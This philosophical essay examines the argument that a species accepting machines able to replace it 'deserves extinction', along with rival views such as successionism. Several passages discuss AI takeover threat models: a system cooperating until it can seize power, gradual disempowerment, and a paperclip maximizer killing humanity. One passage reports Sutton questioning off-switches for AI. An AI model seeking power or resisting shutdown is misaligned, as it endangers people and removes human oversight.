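# Should a species accept machines that can replace it? The "deserves extinction" argument and its rivals

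## What it means for machines to replace a species

Some people hold that a species has surrendered and "deserves extinction" if it knowingly builds machines that can replace it and accepts that prospect. Their reasoning is called the surrender argument here. The species is *Homo sapiens*, and the machines are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that exist now or may exist later. The argument's main rival is successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to succeed humanity, even if humans died out.

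The word "replacement" covers at least five events, which differ a good deal in what humans would lose. Both camps talk about it as if it were a single event.

### Five things people call replacement

The most familiar kind of replacement is substitution at work, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do for pay because the machines do them faster or more cheaply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three camps. Members of one broad and mixed camp expect substitution and nothing more drastic. Even those who foresee near-complete automation think humans will still take part in the economy, if only as owners of capital and as consumers. A translator whose agency has switched to software may be glad of the change if she owns shares in the agency, and still be horrified at the thought of software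 choosing her government.

She fears that humans will lose control over the future, with machines making the decisions that shape what happens next and humans unable to take those decisions back. Amadori and colleagues describe routes ranging from a system that cooperates until it can seize power to humans slowly ceding economic, political and social functions. In the slow route, called gradual disempowerment, nobody ever decides to hand over control. People could lose control without losing their work, or the reverse. In principle, they could keep every job while taking all their orders from a program. A man who has lived through two civil wars could well prefer a competent machine government to another human one and still reject human extinction.

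Humans could also die out gradually, if each generation had too few children to replace itself. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Torres (2023) imagines computer scientists creating a population of intelligent machines, after which *Homo sapiens* simply dwindles away. A couple who decide against having children may feel that nobody would be wronged if everyone freely made the same choice. The same couple would call an engineered plague mass murder, although the species ends either way. Most of the pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour human extinction also insist that it be voluntary, Torres notes in a Truthdig essay, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

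Machines could also replace a species by killing it. In the stock example, someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms that it can use. Hardly anyone defends this, but people who reject it may not mind other ways for the species to end. One commenter on *unpicking extinction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, could not regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor, but saw nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else. He pointed out that people already live with transplanted organs and laser-corrected eyes. His comment shows that a person can hold both opinions without contradiction, though not how common that is.

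The commenter was willing to accept change into something else, by enhancement or by mind uploading. Enhancement means altering human bodies and brains, for instance by editing genes or connecting brains to computers, perhaps so far that the descendants count as a new species. Mind uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's computations. If it worked, the memories, skills, values and consciousness of the original would carry over. Here too, people can accept one and reject the other. A woman might want her descendants to have genes edited to stop ageing, even if they could no longer interbreed with people like her, but believe that an upload of her would only be a copy and that she herself would be dead.

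An argument against one kind of replacement does not automatically count against another. Showing that it would be wrong for machines to kill everyone does not show whether it would be wrong for a population to shrink by choice, and a case for letting software do the accounts does not justify letting it run the state. Some objections concern who suffers during the replacement and who had a say in it. Others concern what exists afterward, and would apply even if the last humans died old and content.

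### Extinction with successors and without

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, signed it. Torres objected that some notable signatories did not use "extinction" in the sense most readers would assume. The word is ambiguous, though the evidence for the charge comes largely from the writings of a few philosophers and technologists, and Torres grants that not every signatory shares their outlook.

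Human extinction is "with successors" if other beings carry on what humans were doing after the last human dies, and "without successors" if nothing does. Torres makes finer distinctions. "Terminal extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently, whatever comes afterwards. "Final extinction" means that it disappears permanently and nothing takes its place. "Normative extinction" means that something does come after humans but lacks a quality it ought to have.

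The paperclip machine is such a case. Torres counts it as a successor, because it comes after humans and takes over their planet, and classes the outcome as normative extinction. On the definition given above, the same outcome is extinction without successors, because making paperclips was nobody's project. The label is hard to choose because whether a machine "carries on" the human project depends on what one thinks that project is. People who value science, happiness or the human family will give different answers about the same machine.

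Many of those answers depend on whether the machines would be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so kicking it wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a car wrongs at most its owner. Torres describes a world exactly like the present one, with the same poetry and laboratories, except that none of its inhabitants is conscious. Many people would say that such a world contains nothing of value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a similar society, technologically advanced and full of complex structures, but with no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. *Unpicking Extinction* objects that Bostrom does not explain what would be bad about it, or for whom. The example still illustrates that machines might continue human science without there being anyone for whom things go well or badly.

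The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, points out that Bostrom defines it as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that the philosopher Toby Ord would extend it to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. On such definitions, "humanity" would survive even if AI replaced every living person. Two people can therefore agree that preventing human extinction is urgent even though one hopes to preserve the species and the other hopes it will be superseded. It is clearer to reserve "human extinction" for the end of *Homo sapiens* and to ask separately what, if anything, comes after it.

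Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. In her view, humanity would end if uploads or AIs replaced humans, even if the machines could do everything humans do. By her definition, humanity can also end while the species survives. If a virus destroyed people's ability to reason, or if they relied on technology so heavily that they lost their intelligence, they would still be *Homo sapiens* but would no longer make art or scientific discoveries. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity would then be extinct.

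The technology version of her example is useful because it describes a loss that counting survivors would not reveal. Her reasoning seems weaker when she applies it to a world where every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Oppressed people are still part of humanity, and that is much of why their oppression is so bad. It seems better to say that humanity can survive but lose most of what made its survival worth wanting.

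### Machines that can replace humans and machines that do

The surrender argument concerns machines that *can* replace humans, which is a weaker condition than actually replacing them. A hospital might own a system capable of running every ward and still keep its doctors in charge. For decades, several governments have owned weapons that could destroy whole countries, but have not used them to do so. Someone can therefore accept that a capable machine exists, or even help build it, while working to stop it from replacing anyone.

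The distinction between machines that can replace humans and machines that do is more reassuring for some kinds of replacement than for others. Employers decide whether to replace workers with machines, but a firm that turns down cheaper machines may lose its customers to a firm that buys them, so machines that can replace workers tend to do so. If the human population shrinks because people have fewer children, the machines' abilities are almost irrelevant.

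Control is the disputed case, and the dispute is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or, on a stronger definition, the combined intelligence of humanity. Amadori and colleagues find that experts who agree such systems may arrive soon disagree about what would happen next. One camp assumes that the operators will keep a superintelligence under control, and worries about which country those operators will serve. The other expects humans to lose control with no means of regaining it. If the second camp is right, there is little or no gap between building a machine that can take over and living under one that has. Much of the moral disagreement over accepting such machines therefore depends on the unsettled factual question of whether humans would keep control of them.

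Machines also gain abilities unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, finish research work on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a new model, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

### Why the question is now practical

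AI systems still depend on people to build, power and direct them, but AI companies have begun to give AI part of the building work, which some experts expect to speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, a figure for August 2026 that covers work under human supervision (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, in Business Standard, describes a stock-market filing according to which Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In November it estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks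 of two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and added that humans remain central. OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise may only reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). All these figures come from the companies themselves, and there is less outside evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company develops AI about twice as fast as a year ago (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, and Anthropic redacted much of the published review. Experts still disagree about whether AI that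 could do most human tasks is achievable in the near term. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect AI to replace human workers but nothing more drastic generally expect slower progress.

### The main positions

People who make the surrender argument think that accepting replacement is a blameworthy way of giving up. Successionists would accept AI in humanity's place, and some would welcome it. Others would accept only certain kinds of machines. The writer and entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, for example, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humans should want it to take over. Transhumanists want humans to use technology to become something more than human, whether or not the present species lasts. Torres, a self-described humanist, opposes any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise the species within the next few centuries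 or millennia. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares care about the welfare of all minds, whatever they run on, but they oppose a rush to superintelligence because they expect it to ruin the hopes of its admirers and kill people now alive, as they explain in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Philosophical pessimists think it would be better if humans died out and left no one like themselves behind. People who expect AI to take over tasks, but never to take control or replace humans, doubt that the choice will ever come up.

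## The argument that accepting replacement is surrender

There is no reliable record of who first said that a species "deserves extinction" if it accepts machines able to replace it. The closest published view comes from someone who would welcome the outcome. In Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone*, Eric Dietrich argues that it would be best for humans, and for the rest of life on Earth, if humans built intelligent machines and afterwards brought about their own extinction. To Dietrich, extinction is a benefit. In the surrender argument it is a penalty, and since nobody seems to have published the reasoning that leads to the penalty, any version of it is a reconstruction. A reasonable one has five premises:

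1. Machines able to replace humans, in control of the future or in existence, put human survival at the discretion of the machines or of their owners.
2. A species has reason, and perhaps a duty, to keep its survival in its own hands.
3. To build such machines, or to tolerate them, while knowing what they can do is to give that up.
4. To give it up without necessity is to surrender.
5. A species that surrenders in this way deserves extinction.

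The first four premises, if true, show that a species which needlessly accepts such machines has surrendered, but not that it deserves anything. Someone could agree with all four and still think that a whole species can't deserve to die out. The argument also doesn't cover substitution at work, at least to begin with. A translator who loses her job to software has lost income and perhaps some pride, but her life doesn't depend on what the software does next.

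### Chess engines, nuclear weapons and stronger allies

A machine can be much better than humans at something without having any power over them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and the best human players now have no realistic chance against the best chess programs. People still play, and the world championship is still a contest between humans. Nobody's survival depends on a chess engine's moves, because it controls nothing beyond the board and anyone can close the program.

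Adding more skills doesn't obviously change this. A system that could play chess, diagnose tumours and design bridges better than anyone would still be at the disposal of the people running it, as long as they could switch it off and manage without it. Premise 1 is true only of machines that people can't stop or can't do without. For example, if a city's water supply depends on a program that nobody understands well enough to replace, a working off switch may be of no use to the city.

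Nuclear weapons are a better case for premise 1, because that premise mentions owners. A warhead has no discretion, but the leaders of nuclear-armed states have a great deal, and most of the people whose lives depend on their restraint never had a vote on any of them. This makes premise 2 ambiguous. It could mean that a species' survival is "in its own hands" whenever some human controls it. Nuclear weapons would then meet the requirement, and so would an obedient superintelligence owned by a single company. Or it could mean that everyone's survival shouldn't depend on a handful of people, a requirement humanity stopped meeting decades ago. The second principle is more sensible, but it has little to do with species or machines. It is the old complaint against unaccountable power, and it would apply equally to a tyrant with a human army.

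The same weapons cause trouble for premise 3. Governments built them knowingly, but South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990. As long as people can take a dangerous machine out of service, they have put their survival at risk without giving up control over it. A defender of the argument can reply that withdrawal is difficult in practice. Other nuclear powers have kept their weapons, partly because none of them trusts its rivals to disarm as well, and companies or countries competing over AI might find themselves similarly stuck. That seems right, but it makes premise 3 depend on whether humans could withdraw a very capable system, and experts disagree about that.

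The last case is reliance on a stronger ally. Iceland has no standing army. It relies on NATO and on a defence agreement with the United States, which could occupy the island whenever it liked. Icelanders have therefore left their safety partly to the discretion of a much stronger ally. Hardly anyone would call this surrender, though Premise 2, taken literally, implies that it is.

The arrangement is tolerable because Iceland can leave it, has other allies, and sits in a part of the North Atlantic that the Americans want to keep secure for their own reasons. If Iceland couldn't leave, had no other allies, and was of no use to its protector, it would depend on the protector's goodwill. Icelanders would then have reason to regret the agreement even if nothing bad had happened yet.

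A narrower version of premise 2 is consistent with all three cases: a species has strong reason not to let its survival depend irrevocably on the goodwill of a party that doesn't need it. This version gives no reason to reject chess engines or most existing software. It counts heavily against building a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, unless there were very good evidence of how it would behave.

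It is still only a reason, and other reasons might outweigh it. To show that it is a duty, one has to say whom humans owe it to. The most plausible candidates are the other people now alive, whom the builders would put at risk without asking, and perhaps people not yet born. A builder who broke such a duty would have wronged those people, but it is less clear that he would have wronged *Homo sapiens* as a species.

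### What makes giving up a surrender

Premise 4 uses "surrender" for any needless giving up of control over one's survival, but the word ordinarily has a narrower meaning. Several other ways to lose or hand over what one has differ in whether they require an opponent, an alternative, knowledge of what one is doing, or a beneficiary.

| | Opponent | Alternative | Knowledge | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
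| Surrender | Required | Required: one could have resisted longer | Required | Not required, though the opponent usually gains |
| Defeat | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required, though the opponent usually gains |
| Suicide | Not required | Required: one could have lived | Required | Not required |
| Bequest | Not required | Required: one could have left it to someone else | Required | Required |
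| Retirement | Not required | Required: one could have stayed on | Required | Not required |

A garrison surrenders when it knowingly gives up to an enemy although it could hold out longer. If the enemy storms the walls while everyone is asleep, the garrison is defeated but has not surrendered. Similarly, if a superintelligence overpowered people without warning, most of them would have had no chance to surrender, though the engineers who built it might be guilty of recklessness or something worse. "Surrender" is also a poor description of gradual disempowerment, in which nobody ever decides to hand over control.

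People friendlier to AI might prefer the words "bequest" or "retirement", but these have limits too. A will takes effect when someone dies but doesn't cause the death, so a species that died because of its successors would not have made a bequest in any normal sense. A retired person is still alive and usually has a pension, so "retirement" might describe humans who give up work, or even government, to machines, but it can't describe extinction. "Suicide" is also awkward, because if every couple freely chose to have no children, the species would end without anyone killing themselves.

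The biggest difficulty for premise 4 is the lack of an opponent. A machine that doesn't exist yet isn't anyone's enemy, and a hospital that buys diagnostic software isn't negotiating terms with it. A defender could say that the machines will become opponents once they have aims that conflict with human ones. He could also replace "surrender" with "abdication", since a king can abdicate without facing an enemy and still be to blame if he leaves his subjects in chaos. "Abdication" keeps most of what premise 4 needs, but it loses some of the disgrace that premise 5 depends on.

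Surrender can be right even when the enemy is real, for instance when it saves a town full of civilians, which is why premise 4 includes "without necessity". Armies do punish commanders who give up too easily. In 1812 the American general William Hull surrendered Detroit to a smaller British force, and a court martial sentenced him to death for cowardice and neglect of duty, although President Madison spared him. The court condemned Hull, not the soldiers he had surrendered. The modern laws of war also forbid killing people who have surrendered, so the military meaning of the word supports premise 5 less than one might expect.

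### Butler's war on the machines

The argument is much older than computers, and its first version was at least partly a joke. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had signed it "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that began with the lever and had already advanced as far as the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He argues that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on plants and animals, so clocks will go extinct if people come to prefer watches.

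Butler concludes that humans are creating their own successors. In time the machines will be stronger than people and better behaved, free of envy, greed and guilty consciences. Humans will be to them roughly what dogs and horses are to humans, and will probably live more comfortably than they do now. He expects the machines to be kind because they will need people to build, feed and repair them. If mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals and their foreign trade at once. Iceland has the same security, because its protector has its own reasons for wanting it around. Butler grants that this security might not last, since machines may one day be able to reproduce without help.

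Butler then calls for "war to the death". He wants every machine destroyed and people returned to their primeval condition. This abrupt turn helps clarify premise 2, because he has just forecast a comfortable future without cruelty. If he has a reason to fight, it must be that humans shouldn't have masters, however kind. Many people would agree with him about human masters, since even a well-treated slave has a complaint. It is hard to say whether that complaint carries over to a machine that governs well, because part of what is wrong with slavery is that the owner uses the slave for his own ends, and a machine government might not do that.

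Butler ends by answering the objection that destroying all the machines is impossible. If it is, he says, human servitude has already begun, and people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. No other early source comes as close to premise 4. The remark also adds to the premise, because acquiescence is an attitude as well as an act, and people who lose control may hate it or not mind.

The argument, though, is set up so that either reply supports it. Anyone who agrees that people should destroy the machines has accepted Butler's conclusion, and anyone who says they can't has apparently proved it. But the word "impossible" is ambiguous. It might mean that the machines would stop people from destroying them, which really would be bondage. Or it might mean that people aren't willing to accept the losses, which today would include most of the world's food supply. Farmers aren't in bondage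 to the plough just because they would starve without it. Also, if the machines truly were beyond human power to destroy, people would have lost and have no alternative left, so the charge of surrender would have to concern something they did earlier, when they could still have stopped.

It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant. The letter also contains a wistful remark about a fertile union between two steam engines. He reused the idea in "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. In the novel, the people of Erewhon have destroyed most of their machinery because of such reasoning, but a rival author thinks that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. If he is right about some machines, the surrender argument doesn't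 apply to them, because people can't surrender to their own limbs. His description fits a spade or a pair of glasses well, but fits a machine with plans of its own rather badly.

### Why people might give in

Butler thought that convenience would gradually lead people into servitude. The philosopher Günther Anders suggested an emotional cause. In a 1956 book, translated as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, he describes the "Promethean shame" people feel when they compare themselves with the things they have made. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* explains that a person can feel this shame while entirely alone, which Anders thought was new in history. The shame includes a wish not to have been born in the old-fashioned way, and to be repairable and replaceable like a machine.

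This would help explain why anyone might give up without being forced to. A man who thinks of himself as a slow, unreliable version of his software may not need much persuading that the software should take over. Anders supplies a motive for surrender that the argument otherwise lacks, but that motive doesn't justify surrendering, and some people who favour AI successors don't feel inferior to machines.

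Joseph Weizenbaum thought that shame was only part of how people react to machines. He was an MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later became a fierce critic of the field. In a conversation first published in 2000 and reprinted by Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed that people feel inferior when they meet a perfect performance, but said that almost every programmer also feels proud of having written the program, even though the machine may be smarter than he is. A passage from Anders on the blog Desperado Philosophy suggests how both men could be right. Most people encounter products as things to buy, and had no part in designing them. So the few people who build the machines may feel most of the pride, while everybody else feels mostly shame. If so, humanity wouldn't be giving in as a single group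 with a shared feeling.

Anders's other main idea is the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, reports that Anders's central example was the hydrogen bomb. People can build it, but they can't picture what it would do or mourn so many dead. Anders meant this as a warning, but it weakens premise 3, which requires that a species knows what it is doing. If the gap is real, the builders of a machine that could replace humans know what they are doing only in a thin sense, because they can describe the danger but can't grasp it.

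The best answer is that a person can be to blame even if he knows little about what will happen. An engineer who knows that nobody can predict how a system will behave, and releases it anyway, can't plead afterwards that he failed to imagine the results. The argument is much weaker when applied to the millions of people who use the system because it came with their phones.

Anders also had a story about deference to machines. As Political Theology retells it, General Douglas MacArthur lost his say over strategy in the Korean War to an "electronic brain". The story is unreliable as history, since the usual account is that President Truman dismissed MacArthur for publicly opposing the government's policy. But it illustrates a kind of giving in that premise 3 could easily miss. The people in charge can give in without building a superior machine, if they believe they have one and stop trusting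 their own judgment.

Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, complains that Anders treats all this as a failing of humans in general. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey asks what happened to competition and the accumulation of capital in this account, and who is supposed to resist the machines. The objection has force even for readers who aren't socialists. An account in which workers, consumers and owners all suffer from the same gap overlooks the owners' decisions, and according to premise 1, human survival might come to depend on those decisions.

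Weizenbaum's best-known attack was on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who looked forward in his book *Mind Children* to robots taking over from biological humans. The harshest remarks attributed to Weizenbaum come second-hand. A 1995 passage in Wired magazine, which Elon University reproduces, paraphrases him as complaining that the book is as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In their conversation, Pörksen attributes to him the claim that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity" and asks him to explain it. Weizenbaum doesn't disown the wording, and he defends the comparison.

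Weizenbaum had fled Germany as a Jewish boy in 1936, and he said it was no surprise that he was drawn to this analogy with the Nazis. He didn't claim that Moravec was a Nazi, but he thought that both degraded human beings and dreamed of a perfect new man. The Nazis called Jews vermin, which made it easier to murder them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the brain merely a "meat machine", and Weizenbaum thought that such language destroys reverence for people and makes their possible end seem bearable. He objected to the word "merely". He accepted that comparing people to machines can be useful in science, as long as nobody takes the comparison for a complete description.

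The comparison with the Nazis is weak in one important respect. The Nazis called other people vermin and exempted themselves, whereas anyone who calls humans meat machines includes himself and his own children, so this language is unlikely to incite violence against a particular group. But Weizenbaum's claim that it can make the end of humanity seem bearable doesn't depend on the comparison, because people who think they are replaceable hardware have one less reason to object when somebody proposes to replace them.

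Weizenbaum believed that such machines would come only in the distant future, if at all. His objection doesn't depend on that forecast, because he thought the damage was already happening in how people saw themselves. He recalled the crowds that cheered for Hitler and said that people had "enthusiastically and repeatedly surrendered" in the twentieth century. This implies that people can surrender their claim to the future through their beliefs, long before such machines exist. Premise 3 mentions only building and tolerating, so it would have to be broadened to cover this kind of surrender.

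Someone can believe that humans will lose without wanting them to. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* finds it more remarkable that some writers advocate the end of humanity so wholeheartedly than that they predict it. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, Moravec cheerfully concluded that humanity had less than a hundred years left and suggested ways to speed up its end. If the charge of surrender fits anyone, it fits someone like Moravec better than a pessimist who expects the same outcome and dreads it.

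Yet Weizenbaum is an awkward ally for people who use the phrase "deserves extinction". He objected to ways of talking that make the end of humanity easier to bear, and saying that humans deserve it is surely one of them.

### A ban on machines and the dignity of persons

People can surrender only if they could also refuse, and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) imagines a civilisation that refused. Thousands of years before the story begins, humans fought a crusade against computers and conscious robots, called the Butlerian Jihad. Many readers think the name refers to Samuel Butler. By the time of the story, premise 2 has become law through a religious commandment that forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

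One character in *Dune* explains the crusade by saying that people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only allowed other people, who had the machines, to enslave them. She is worried about the machines' owners, and the ban doesn't remove that worry. The humans of *Dune* live under an emperor and feuding noble houses, and they train certain people from childhood to do the work that computers used to do. Premise 2 fails to distinguish a species' control over its survival from its members' control over their own lives, and in the novel humanity has the first while a few aristocrats deny the second to nearly everyone. Because *Dune* is fiction, it isn't evidence about whether a real ban would hold or what harm it would do.

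Pope Leo XIV approaches the question through individual people. The stated subject of the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed the letter on 15 May, and the Vatican released it ten days later. The signing date links AI to a long line of Catholic teaching about work, because it fell exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical about industrial workers and their employers.

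In that teaching, every human being has dignity because they are made in the image of God. People don't earn it through ability or lose it through bad behaviour. Weizenbaum held a similar view, though he told Pörksen that he wasn't defending any organised religion. He said that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can do, such as play chess well. He thought that even people who take comfort in what machines still can't do were making this mistake.

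Dignity of this kind makes premise 2 easier to defend. If dignity doesn't depend on performance, being outperformed gives nobody a reason to step aside. Without it, someone could argue that humans were entitled to run the world while they were the cleverest things in it, and that the entitlement passes to whatever is cleverer. But this dignity belongs to persons. It is a strong reason not to kill people or treat them as obsolete equipment, but it is less clear what it implies about a species that dwindles without anyone being mistreated.

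It also fits badly with premise 5. If nobody can forfeit their dignity, even people who shamefully surrendered would keep theirs, and their lives would be as worth protecting as before. Someone who rejects the religious basis will need another account of why humans have this dignity, and will then have to ask whether a machine could have it too.

### The language of war and the language of family

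Butler described machines being born with humans as midwives, then proclaimed war on them. Most later writers use the language of either war or family. Words like "surrender" and "treason" treat the question as a war, as does Truthdig's title, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, while "children" and "heirs" treat the machines as family. Writers who adopt either vocabulary assume much of what they need to argue.

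Talk of war assumes that there are two sides, that people belong to one of them by birth, and that whatever the machines gain, humans lose. It also assumes that people owe their side loyalty. A Swiss citizen can't commit treason against Norway, because he owes Norway no allegiance. Likewise, an engineer can be a traitor to his species only if he owes it loyalty, so calling him one assumes an answer to one of the main questions in dispute. The vocabulary of war also makes it hard to describe machines and people simply living alongside each other, since in a war that could only be a truce.

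People who look forward to AI successors now often describe them as family. Truthdig reports that Moravec called the machines "the children of our minds". In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he proposed building "robot children" suited to modern conditions, for which human brains had not evolved. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, asked whether anyone with a child would want a button to turn the child off if it did the wrong thing.

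The question is shocking because a child is a moral patient. Nobody objects to an off switch on a lawnmower. Calling an AI a child assumes that it is more like the child than the lawnmower, which has to be established first. If the AI is a moral patient, a button that killed it might be wrong, but that wouldn't mean its makers should have no control over it. Parents stop their children from doing dangerous things, and courts imprison adults who hurt people.

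Family language also makes it seem natural for the older generation to die and the younger one to carry on. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to kill them, and many countries bar murderers from inheriting from their victims. Someone who calls machines humanity's heirs therefore assumes that something other than the machines will kill humans, or at least that nobody will have wronged them.

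Weizenbaum noticed that the people who compared machines to children were men in a field dominated by men, and he suspected that they envied women's ability to give birth. He may have been right about some of them, but their motive doesn't show whether the comparison is a good one.

Comparing machines to children also doesn't commit anyone to handing over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose the rush to superintelligence, write on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that people might one day think of thinking, feeling machines as humanity's children, and that it would be a betrayal to enslave them and treat them cruelly. People who take that seriously have a reason to build such machines more slowly, as a couple might put off having a child until they knew how to look after one.

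## Whether a species can deserve extinction

Even if needlessly accepting machines that can replace humans counts as surrender, the surrender argument needs separate support for its last step, that a species that surrenders deserves extinction. People do foolish and cowardly things every day without deserving death.

### What it takes to deserve something

Much of the modern discussion of desert goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1963 essay "Justice and Personal Desert". Feinberg thought that if someone deserves a treatment, it is fitting for them to get it because of something they are or have done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pattern as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the subject, M the treatment and B the basis. A student deserves a good grade because she wrote a good paper. In the surrender argument, humanity deserves extinction because it needlessly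 accepted machines that can replace it.

Feinberg distinguished deserving something from being entitled to it, which depends on rules. Babcock explains the difference with a footrace in which the fastest runner loses because of an injury. The injured runner may have deserved to win, but the runner who crossed the line first is entitled to the trophy. No law or treaty makes extinction the penalty for a careless species, so nobody can point to a rule to defend the claim that such a species deserves extinction.

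The basis must also be a fact about whoever deserves the treatment. This requirement alone excludes very little, since even belonging to the same species as an engineer in California is a fact about a baby in Lagos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* discusses a similar puzzle about an innocent man whose punishment would have good consequences. That is a fact about him too, but nobody thinks he deserves punishment for it, and one explanation is that he isn't responsible for that fact.

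Some kinds of desert don't require responsibility. Diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, and a sick child deserves her parents' sympathy. But *Desert* (2002), an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives punishment as perhaps the most obvious case in which responsibility is necessary. The surrender argument treats extinction as a penalty, so it works only if the species is responsible for what it did.

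Many philosophers think that a person can't deserve punishment for a crime they haven't committed yet, even if they certainly will commit it, though others have offered counterexamples. Humanity hasn't yet put itself at the mercy of machines, so at most it would deserve extinction if it did.

The penalty also has to be in proportion to the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes this as a central commitment of retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. "An eye for an eye" was originally meant to limit revenge, so that a man who had lost an eye couldn't take a life. No penalty for a species could be greater than extinction, so the wrong would have to be enormous.

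Someone could try to avoid these conditions by treating humanity as a thing instead of an agent. People say that a beautiful old city deserves to survive, or that the scene of a massacre deserves demolition, without supposing that the buildings did anything. But people empty a building before demolishing it, which can't be done with a species because it consists of people. This approach also gives up the accusation, since nobody thinks a building should be ashamed, and calling something surrender is meant to imply that somebody should be.

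### Whether humanity acts, or only some humans do

A small number of physicists split the atom, though people say that humanity did. The philosopher H. D. Lewis thought that only individuals can be guilty, and in 1948 he called collective responsibility "barbarous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) contrasts this with the view of Peter French, who thought that a group can be to blame if it is organised in the right way. Some things are done only by groups, as when a team loses a football match or a legislature passes an amendment. The groups French had in mind, such as companies and governments, have a procedure for making decisions, defined roles, and stricter rules for their members than for outsiders. People who merely have something in common, such as a surname, don't have these as a group.

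Humanity seems much more like the people who share a surname than like a group that makes decisions together. It never met to decide whether to build AI. The United Nations comes closest to a body that could decide for everyone, but its members are governments, and no company needs its permission to train a model. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defend the idea of group agents, say that a group is to blame only if the matter is grave, it fully knows its guilt, and it fully consents. Building machines that could replace everyone is certainly grave, but most people know little about it and nobody has asked for their consent.

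The most promising argument for blaming humanity anyway draws on Virginia Held's work. She describes strangers who watch someone being beaten to death. None of them could stop the attack alone, but several together could, and Held thinks they are to blame for failing to organise themselves. Similarly, one might blame humanity for never becoming a group that could refuse machines able to replace it.

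Held's strangers are in the same place, can all see the attack, and can talk to one another, but eight billion people have no common language, and even experts disagree about whether the machines are dangerous. Her argument works much better for a few powerful governments, whose leaders can contact each other directly. It gives no grounds for blaming people who were unable to help, so it can't apply to infants. It also supports blaming the strangers, but not killing them.

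Karl Jaspers went further than Held. Writing about German guilt after the Second World War, he argued that human solidarity makes each person partly responsible for every injustice in the world, especially those committed with their knowledge. But he considered people guilty only if they failed to do whatever they could to prevent the injustice, and most people can't do much. Jaspers also thought that only God could judge this sort of guilt, so it would be odd to use his argument to conclude that a species deserves extinction.

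Jan Narveson's approach makes the verdict even harder to defend. He thinks members bear less responsibility for what their group does if they couldn't choose whether to join it, and even less if they can't leave. People don't choose to be born human, and they can leave the species only by dying.

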